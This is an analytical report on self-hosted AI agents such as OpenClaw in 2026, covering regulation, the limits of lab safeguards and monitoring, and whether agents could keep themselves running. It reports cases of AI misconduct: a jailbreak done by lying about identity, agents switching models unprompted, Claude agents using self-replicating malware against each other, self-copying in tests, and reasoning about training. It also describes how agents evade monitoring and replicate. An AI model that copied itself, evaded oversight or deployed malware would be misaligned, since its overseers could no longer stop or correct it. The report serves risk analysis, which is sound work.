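| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Voluntary | Only if they choose to follow it | Nobody |
| Chinese industry ministry's notice on OpenClaw | Early February 2026 | A warning | As advice | Nobody directly |
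| Chinese restrictions in state bodies | March 11, 2026 | Binding on state enterprises and agencies | Only at work, if they work there | The authorities and the employer |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, commercial makers | Reporting from September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 | Binding, with fines | Only if they supply an agent commercially | National market authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, open-source stewards | Main duties from December 11, 2027 | Binding, without fines | No, because a steward must be an organization | National market authorities |

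NIST, the US standards body, started an initiative to develop common standards for agents, including ways to secure them and establish their identity. These standards could affect hobbyists indirectly. If government agencies or large companies bought only software that met them, OpenClaw's corporate partners would have a reason to build them into the shared code.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger* lists the Chinese ministry's notice among the early security warnings about OpenClaw. The March restrictions went further, but they applied to workplaces and did not ban the software. The Chinese authorities may have more power over hobbyists through the cloud companies that host many of the exposed copies, because those companies could disconnect a customer if the government told them to.

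The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the strictest of these measures. It covers software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Makers must ship products with secure default settings, protect stored data by means such as encryption, and provide security updates. How far each requirement goes depends on the product's risks. A company selling an agent with OpenClaw's defaults would probably have to explain why it left secrets unencrypted and the sandbox off. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

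Since September, makers have also had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, a maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the people who maintain it and share any fix it has written. OpenClaw could then receive more fixes from the companies that build on it, but those fixes would not reach hobbyists who never update.

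The OpenClaw Foundation appears to be an open-source steward, an organization that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some serious problems. The authorities can order it to correct its failings but cannot fine it, and it does not have to meet the secure-default requirements that apply to commercial makers.

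The Act does not cover a hobbyist who gives away an agent without making money from it. A hobbyist who starts selling the agent can become a maker, with all of a maker's duties, although the smallest firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The landlord has no duties because the Act regulates people who supply software, not those who use it. If her agent began to harm strangers, the authorities would have to rely on other laws, or on the companies that provide its server, accounts and model.

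## How far laboratory safety practices reach at the end of 2026

A frontier laboratory's precautions cover part of what happens on the landlord's laptop if her agent runs on Claude or GPT, but almost none of them apply if she switches to an open-weight model on her own hardware.

Frontier laboratories rely on six main practices. They train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore hostile text, test them before release, monitor how customers use them, suspend abusive accounts, cancel leaked keys, and contain unreleased models inside the company. The table compares these practices across four ways of running a self-hosted agent.

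| Practice | Hosted model, operator's own account | Hosted model, stolen or resold key | Several providers | Open-weight model, private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Works, with known failures | Works equally well | Depends on which model gets the request | Works until someone removes it |
| Testing before release | Covers the model, not the operator's setup | Covers the model, not the setup | Covers each model separately | Depends on the developer |
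| Monitoring | Provider can check every request | Provider sees the requests under the wrong name | Each provider sees only its share | None |
| Suspending accounts | Stops the agent until it gets another model | Cuts off the victim as well | Removes one model | No account to suspend |
| Cancelling leaked keys | Protects the operator | Ends the theft once someone notices | Each provider has to do it | No model key to cancel |
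| Containing unreleased models | Ends at release | Ends at release | Ends at release | Ends when the files are published |

### What training carries into other people's software

Training changes the model itself, so its effects remain on any platform, whether the operator paid for the API key or stole it. In the February experiment with six OpenClaw agents, the models refused several attacks while running on machines that neither Anthropic nor Moonshot controlled.

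Laboratories describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers the model's behavior as an agent without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reported. But Anthropic found that in some circumstances it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

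Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with harmless security work and with "dual-use" tasks, which could serve either defense or attack, but it also refused malicious requests least often. An operator who upgrades an agent to a newer model may therefore get more ability and fewer refusals.

How well a model resists prompt injection also depends heavily on what it is doing. VentureBeat reports that in tests described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, all 200 attempts to hijack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and had extra time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

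If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 percent. The model must have resisted some attacks almost every time and fallen for others easily. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than they would if each were independent, though they still help a lot. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, but an OpenClaw agent that controls a web browser is probably closer to the graphical test than to the coding one.

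Some of a model's good behavior comes from the service around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, so anyone can use it, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The provider's filters still apply to a self-hosted agent, but the instructions in the laboratory's own app do not. In September, Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. An operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw does not get that improvement.

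### Testing and containment before release

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in Claude Code and in computer-use settings. The landlord would run it with her own skills, months of notes and permission to open all her files, a combination nobody tests before she turns it on.

The written policies behind these tests have the same limit. OpenAI's two policies govern its own conduct, so a customer who leaves an agent running for a month with access to a bank account breaches neither. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the risks of hacking, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of harmful manipulation, and of loss of control. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and goes further than the law in some places.

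Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, separately for use inside and outside the company. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in certain contexts, less likely in outside use than in its own. But it is less confident of preventing such harm outside, which it rates as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", compared with "likely" inside the company.

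This difference makes sense because Anthropic's staff can confine an agent used inside the company to a sandbox, block risky actions automatically and review the code it writes, while the landlord has to decide for herself whether to do any of this on her laptop.

Anthropic also lists reasons to doubt its assessment, including that models may have hidden abilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. By September, its overall risk rating was slightly higher, at low.

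Containment applies only before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions into three stages. Researchers keep new models in sandboxes, the company closely monitors models its staff use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment apply once customers have access. Good containment protects the landlord from OpenAI's experiments, including the kind that used strangers' exposed keys in July, but not from her own agent.

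Containment and monitoring are also expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the controls OpenAI introduced in August added 20 percent to the computing needed during development. Few hobbyists would choose to pay 20 percent more for a second system to monitor their agent.

### Monitoring and the attack on 14 companies

A provider can observe far more activity than any single operator. Willison pointed out that OpenAI can look for new attack patterns across all its users, so a prompt injection that works against one of them should soon stop working. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes automated monitors that the company can update quickly after discovering a new attack. The monitors can also catch people using OpenAI's service to develop an attack before they try it on anyone.

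Single requests often look harmless, so providers have started comparing them over time. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing in August with some business and API customers. (An API lets outside software, such as OpenClaw, call a model.) The system links related requests, including coordinated activity across accounts, and reports only the kind of activity it finds. OpenAI does not keep the prompts, and its staff do not see them.

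The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia contrasted OpenAI's arrangement with that of Anthropic, which wants to keep enough material to investigate a case itself. OpenAI has the alert but relies on the customer for the evidence. This could work well when the customer is a bank, but a small startup that runs agents for other people may have poor records, and an intruder may have altered them.

Monitoring did not prevent a young man in Ethiopia from using Claude and OpenAI's Codex to take over several personal servers and get data from at least 14 companies. He also tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency, but failed. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) summarizes these findings, which the security group OALABS Research published in June 2026.

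He was not an expert. His instructions were vague and full of typos, and Claude wrote all the code. He got past Claude's refusals by lying about who he was, and Claude also estimated how much money he could make from the companies.

He also ran Claude on the servers he had taken over. Claude's model files are not available for download, so he must have copied only the agent software. The agent still had to call a hosted model at each step, so the provider could have seen what was happening. But the case came to light because the owner of one of the servers contacted OALABS. The researchers learned the attacker's name and location because he had asked the same agent to edit his résumé.

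This should have been one of the easier cases for a laboratory, because the attacker used hosted models, apparently through his own account, and made little effort to hide. Anthropic's tighter controls on its strongest models did not help. According to Kashif, the safeguards on Fable redirect dangerous requests to Opus, a less capable model, and the attacker was using Opus all along.

This case shows that a beginner could do serious damage before anyone stopped him. One case is not enough to tell how often monitoring fails, since attempts that a provider blocks rarely make the news.

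### What happens when a provider acts

When OpenAI identifies an abuser, it may ban the person's other accounts as well as the one it caught, and try to detect new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of an OpenAI statement. On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated "distillation" campaign, in which people use one model's answers to train another. A provider would probably have to compare many accounts to notice such a campaign.

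Suspending a self-hosted agent's access to its model takes effect quickly but doesn't stop everything. The landlord's agent would stop answering tenants at once, because it cannot plan its next step without a model. Commands already running on her laptop would continue, and the agent's keys to her email and calendar would still work because the model provider did not issue them. She could then connect a different model and carry on.

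That last possibility helps an honest operator whose account a provider has suspended by mistake. It also means that suspension alone cannot permanently shut down an agent whose operator wants to keep it running.

### Stolen and resold access

The newest official evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on November 24 reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using agent software originally designed to test an organization's own defenses. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

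Stolen and resold keys both weaken a laboratory's control. Someone using one still gets the laboratory's trained model and its filters, because the requests go to the same service. But the provider's records point to the victim of the theft, as in the 2024 "LLMjacking" cases.

If the provider suspends the whole account, the victim loses access along with the thief. Cancelling the stolen key is better because the owner can get a new one and continue. But somebody has to notice the theft first, which is harder when the key was taken from a private laptop than when it was in public code.

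AI has also made neglected keys more dangerous. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. An old key in an abandoned OpenClaw folder was always a risk, but there used to be a fair chance that nobody would find it.

Resale makes account records harder to interpret. A reseller can send many buyers' requests through one account, so that homework, role-play and a hacking attempt all appear to come from the same customer. The provider may not be able to tell how many people use the account, and banning the reseller does not identify any of them.

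Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars companies that build Claude Code into their own products from paying for or reselling Claude usage on behalf of their users. Each user must sign in with their own account or key. Developers also may not collect people's Claude logins, and Anthropic can enforce these rules without warning.

These rules help ensure that each request comes from an identifiable customer. Legitimate startups will probably comply because they have a business to lose, but the rules will not deter criminal resellers, who are already selling stolen access.

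The NCSC's report found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Current attack agents are also "noisy", or easy for defenders to spot, although future ones may be stealthier. But many amateur operators lack good security practice, and larger organizations have trouble with it too. The attack software that the agency sees most was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission.

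### Agents divided among several providers

An operator can connect one agent to several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Operators may do this for innocent reasons, such as saving money or keeping the agent running when one service fails, but the effect on monitoring is the same.

Each provider sees only the requests that its own model answers. Suppose an agent spends a week gathering information about someone, then writes an article attacking them. If the agent uses one company's model for the research and another's for the writing, the first company sees many web searches and the second sees a strongly worded article. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing was designed to find patterns that emerge over time, but it can examine only the requests that reach OpenAI.

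The quality of safety training also varies between models. An agent that can call four models is roughly as cautious as the least cautious of them, because it can send a request that one model refuses to another. Testing each model separately also does not show how the models behave as parts of one agent, where one model reads notes that another wrote.

Withdrawing the models of an agent that uses several providers would stop it only if every provider acted. The first provider to notice a problem may not know that the others are involved. Providers are therefore poorly placed to stop the agent as a last resort. The company that hosts the agent's machine is better placed to do so, if anyone can identify it.

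### How far behind open-weight models are

When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider can check requests or suspend an account. An ordinary hobbyist still benefits from the developer's safety training and testing, but a determined user can undo the training.

If the *Singapore Consensus* estimate of a 3-to-12-month lag applies to hacking, open-weight models could match the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sometime between October 2026 and July 2027. It may take longer, because that attack relied mostly on an unreleased model, but defenders would still have only months to prepare.

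The gap matters less when targets are poorly defended. The NCSC already considers open models "capable", even though the attack tools gave criminals no new abilities, because its point was about speed, cost and persistence. A model that is a year behind can still try a stolen password on a thousand services overnight, and an operator who never installed OpenClaw's January fix is vulnerable to much older technology.

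There are good arguments for open-weight models too. They keep an operator's email off other companies' computers, and they let people study them closely. Hugging Face also relied on one to investigate the July attack. The main safeguard for small models that run on a laptop is their limited ability.

### Third-party agents on subscription accounts

A laboratory can influence an amateur platform by changing its own subscription terms, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Many people had been running OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes an email telling subscribers that from April 4 they could no longer use their subscription limits for outside agent software, "including OpenClaw".

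Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that after this change, users could still connect Claude models to outside agents if they paid for what they used. According to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max and Team plans*, subscribers could claim a one-time credit until April 17 and spend it on Anthropic's own products or third-party ones. TechRadar reports that the credit equaled the price of a month's subscription.

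The main reason seems to have been cost. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains that Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse text the model has already processed, which saves computation. An agent that runs day and night on a fixed monthly fee is also a bad deal for the company supplying the model.

In May, Anthropic planned to readmit outside agents on a separate monthly credit that would expire if unused, but it put the plan on hold on June 15. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* stated then that nothing had changed and that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". That is hard to reconcile with the April email, unless Anthropic had relaxed the block by then. On October 7 it added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

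The general rule leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* describes an API key as the preferred way to connect outside software, including open-source projects. Anthropic may let paying subscribers use certain outside tools if they have turned on usage credits, and may charge that use to the credits. It prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to its servers.

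Some partners' tools can ask to use the allowance in a customer's ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*. The customer can limit how much each tool uses, and the tool does not get access to past conversations. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* says sharing is off until the customer turns it on. The first partners OpenAI names include GitLab, Notion and Supabase, but not OpenClaw, although OpenClaw's setup can start from an existing ChatGPT subscription.

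These policies mostly concern money and identity, but they also affect safety. If an agent is billed per request, the bill may remind an absent operator that it exists, and an agent on prepaid credit stops when the credit runs out. A usage limit also restricts how much a hijacked agent can do. On a flat-rate plan, a forgotten agent can keep running for as long as the subscription renews.

Anthropic changed the terms for a large number of OpenClaw users over one weekend, which no regulator has done. A laboratory could also use its terms to require a sandbox or human approval of risky actions. This would be difficult to enforce because the laboratory sees the agent's requests but cannot inspect the machine that sends them. Operators who disliked the conditions could also switch to another company or to an open-weight model.

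### Safer agents and what operators still decide

Laboratories can also compete with amateur platforms by offering safer alternatives. OpenAI's Dots, introduced in September, are always-on agents that do much of what people want from OpenClaw. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes giving each dot its own computer, so it does not start out with access to its owner's whole disk. The owner can set rules about what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts.

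That is a much better starting point than a program that has full access to a laptop and runs commands without approval. OpenAI can presumably also repair a fault in every dot at once, but a serious mistake by OpenAI could affect them all too, much as one database setting exposed all of Moltbook's agents. OpenAI has far more security staff than Moltbook had, so this seems a reasonable trade for most people.

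A dot still has to read messages from strangers, and its owner still chooses which accounts to connect. OpenAI offers stronger protection against prompt injection as an option called Lockdown Mode. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in June that the feature was for the small group of users who might need it. OpenAI thus faces the same trade-off between safety and usefulness as OpenClaw's maintainers.

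For people who prefer to run their own agent, OpenAI has published an account of how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company. OpenAI combines a sandbox, automatic review, identities for the agents and records of what they do, directed by services it trusts. A skilled hobbyist could imitate much of this, but someone who had OpenClaw installed for them at a public event in Shenzhen probably could not.

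Relying on laboratories makes the most sense for the model's own behavior, because better training reaches every platform that uses the model, including badly configured ones, with no effort from the operator. Such training might have prevented both the deletion of Summer Yue's email and MJ Rathbun's article. Laboratories also decide when to release their strongest models and to whom, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

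In most of the amateur incidents, the operator or the platform had created the danger before the model did anything. A provider cannot narrow the permissions on someone else's mail account, move keys out of an unencrypted file, or install an update on a rented server. It also cannot easily tell when an operator has forgotten about an agent, because an agent that runs every thirty minutes sends the same requests whether or not anyone reads the results.

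## Could an unsupervised agent keep itself running?

A provider may not notice that an operator has forgotten an agent, but so far someone has always been able to stop a runaway agent by taking away its key, account or machine. To withstand all three measures, an agent would need another place to run, a way to pay for it, and the ability to copy itself there. It would also have to go unnoticed while doing this, and then survive attempts to remove it. Researchers tested several of these abilities in 2026, mostly one or two at a time.

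### Copying a model or only its instructions

An agent on a hosted model can copy its personality file, notes, skills and keys, but not the model itself. These files are small and take seconds to copy. Every copy still has to call the model's provider for each step, so if a thousand copies share one key, the provider can stop them all by cancelling it.

An agent that also copies the model's files no longer needs a provider, which makes this kind of copy the hardest to stop. It is also the hardest kind to make, because it requires an open-weight model or a stolen closed one, and a receiving machine that can store the files and is powerful enough to run the model. One model in the tests below takes up about 119 gigabytes.

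A provider can restrict an agent without cutting it off. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers risky, in which its Astra model refuses more kinds of hacking requests. But Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the security laboratory Irregular saw agents switch their own underlying model without anyone telling them to. An agent that could do this and had a second provider's key might keep running after losing access to the first.

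### Obtaining computing power

An agent can rent a computer or break into one. The best new evidence on breaking in is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), which describes the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network has stronger security than earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

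Three conditions made the attack easier: the institute had turned off the models' hacking safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A hobbyist could afford that, but would get the version with safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

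Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones.

An agent that took over an office network might still have nowhere to run its own model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, points out that few servers on the internet have powerful enough graphics processors and identifies finding such machines as the likely main bottleneck. It is unknown how many of the exposed OpenClaw machines have such processors.

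Cheap household devices might get around this shortage. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across 15 physical Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced only 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 21 minutes. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

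The smallest models are still poor at simple jobs. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a model with 1 billion parameters control of three devices in his house, and it tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist.

The closest real event is the Hugging Face attack, but the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers.

### Paying for it

There is much less evidence on whether an agent could cover its own costs. Air and colleagues put the rental price of hardware for their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. Their largest model needs hardware costing $5 to $8 an hour, or at least $3,600 a month. An enthusiastic operator could afford the smaller bill for quite a while, but an abandoned agent would have to earn the money. Air and colleagues and Zhou and Freeman supplied the machines in their studies and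 did not test whether an agent could do that.

The real events involve agents making money for people. In the letssendit scheme, for example, the organizer collected what the agents paid.

An agent running on somebody else's computer may not need an income, because the owner pays the bills, but it then has to keep the owner from noticing it.

### Copying the model's files

Air and colleagues published the most detailed test of copying in May. They gave an agent one prompt to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find the weakness, get the login details, move the files and start the copy without help. The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT instead installed an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because their own files are not available.

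| Model doing the copying | Model it copied | Runs refused | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
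| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The 81 percent result for Opus 4.6 shows that a hosted model can set up an open-weight model, not that Claude can copy itself. The open-weight model would keep running after Anthropic cut off Opus 4.6.

The copies could also make further copies. Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there. In separate tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19 percent of the time at the first machine, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. An agent with one try at each machine would have about a one in a thousand chance of getting through all three. But a real agent could keep trying, and newer models are better.

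Each target had one simple, deliberate flaw and no defenses. Each also stored its login details where an intruder could find them, which is rare on real websites. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. They acknowledge all of this and describe the copying, more than the break-in, as their main contribution.

Zhou and Freeman's October study looked at cheaper hardware. They simulated a network of eight Android devices and planted an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one of them. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which is a few weeks away.

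The worm's copies could also learn from each other. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026).

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, thought the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the devices required no login. The missing login is the most serious objection because it removed a step at which a real worm might fail. Saxton notes that the study calls its results an upper bound for this reason, and states, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The orders to spread matter less because a person could give the same orders.

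The newest replication paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), is more theoretical. It examines whether a model could reproduce without access to its own files. The model would have to write the code for its successor's design and training, as well as the training data. Unlike exact copies, successors made this way can differ from their parent, so in principle they could evolve. Most experiments use models with at most 1.2 million parameters, more than 20,000 times smaller than the one on the TV boxes. The paper later turns to one ordinary pre-trained model, but it is about how replication could work and has little bearing on today's hobby agents.

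### Going unnoticed

Models seem to be improving faster at breaking into systems than at evading detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51.

Copying a whole model is also conspicuous because it involves a huge file transfer and then heavy use of a graphics processor. But Air and colleagues warn that both are normal at companies that work with AI, and that their agents moved and installed the files differently from run to run, which makes it harder to write a rule for detecting the copying. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with a 2024 figure for how long businesses take to detect an intrusion, a median of 10 days. In that time, an agent could make 240 one-hour copies in a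 row if it kept finding suitable machines.

The real events point both ways. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, while the edits to the German wiki went unnoticed for months.

### Surviving a coordinated response

Nobody has published a test of whether replicating agents could survive an organized attempt to remove them. The available evidence is expert judgment, supported by smaller incidents.

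Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. They also expect it to spread slowly, doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month. Defenders would have time to organize, provided someone noticed the first few hundred infections.

Defenders could also repair the weakness that let the worm in. Requiring a login on the devices in the Anthropic test would have blocked the route the worm used. An ordinary worm that depends on one flaw runs out of targets once people fix that flaw, but Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI worm could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Repairs to cheap hardware also tend to be slow, and the owner of a TV box may not know it needs one.

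Even a company that owns all the machines can miss something, as OpenAI did when it first shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack. Responding to copies on strangers' computers would require many device makers, hosting companies and network operators to cooperate, probably in several countries.

### Told to persist, hijacked, or acting on its own aims

In both replication studies, the agents spread because people told them to. An instruction is the easiest way to give an agent a motive to keep itself running, and MJ Rathbun's operator had given a mild one by telling the agent to schedule its own work. An agent can keep following such an instruction after the person who gave it has changed their mind. In Palisade's four-country test, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so the later copies would still have had it if someone had stopped the first machine.

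A hijacker has good reasons to keep an agent running and hidden, but also to keep it under control. The hijacker could still lose that control by accident, especially if the agent was designed to spread.

The evidence that agents try to keep running for their own reasons is much weaker. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models tried to copy themselves, including one where Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials. The researchers had trained that model on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had not seen models spontaneously try to replicate in its tests, even though their measured ability to do so had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

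An agent can also do something dangerous to complete an ordinary task. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model competing instructions for rewriting a shared program, each on its own virtual machine. The agents used self-replicating malware against each other, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, although people had given them only the goals and not the method. For someone running several agents on one project, this is a more realistic worry than an agent with a secret plan.

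Newer evidence about models' own aims comes from GLM-5.3, the successor to the model in the worm test. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in transcripts read at the safety group Apollo Research, the model occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions might affect its later training. In some cases it considered that misbehaving now could make similar behavior more likely in future models.

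This kind of reasoning matters because a model with a bad goal could use it to preserve that goal by behaving well during training. In Apollo's examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts to work out what training would reward. They did not report GLM-5.3 trying to copy itself or avoid shutdown. The finding is a reason to examine models more closely during training, especially open-weight ones.

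### Why amateur platforms could make lasting loss of control more likely

The strongest case for this view starts with the tens of thousands of agents that already run unattended with keys and broad permissions. Many of their operators will not install fixes. If a replicating agent escaped its operator's control, it would find machines and accounts that nobody was watching. Some operators would also start such an agent on purpose, as the ChaosGPT prank suggested in 2023.

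Capable models that run without a provider are now available to these people. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could develop complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

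The evidence supports this case on agents' ability and the lack of an off switch, but it is weaker on the role of the platforms. Palisade's agents ran on Codex and Qwen Code, coding tools from large companies, so a determined person does not need OpenClaw to attempt replication. An exposed OpenClaw server may also be too weak to run a good model. It could easily hold a copy of an agent's instructions and a stolen key, but the model provider can shut down that kind of copy.

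The case that an unsupervised agent could keep itself running becomes much stronger if small models improve as quickly as Zhou and Freeman expect. The neglected laptops and rented servers now mostly useful for their keys could then run the agent themselves.

### Why they may mostly produce ordinary crime and early warnings

The opposing view is that amateur agents are insecure software and will cause the problems insecure software usually causes. A program that spreads beyond a criminal's control attracts attention without earning the criminal any more money. Defenders have also dealt with worms for decades, and in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the innovation specialist Antoine Casanova-Mazet described Palisade's result as "more a worm with a planner attached".

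The failures also teach people something while they are still cheap, as Summer Yue's deleted email did.

This view fits the incidents of 2023 to 2026 very well. None of the known amateur cases involved an agent that copied its own model to new machines, earned enough to cover its costs and resisted removal. The tests that came closest relied on poorly defended targets or on access that had been left open.

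But most of those incidents involved models that could not have done it. Claude's success rate in the Palisade test rose from 6 percent with Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6 nine months later, so a clean record with older models offers only limited reassurance about newer ones. Calling the result a worm is not very comforting either, because a worm can cause a bounded loss of control without having aims of its own. Early warnings also do little about forgotten agents, because their operators will not act on them.

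For 2026, the argument that the main risk is ordinary crime has better evidence. Its weakness is that it depends on few machines being able to run a capable model. More machines will be able to do so as small models improve, even if the people who run neglected agents change nothing.
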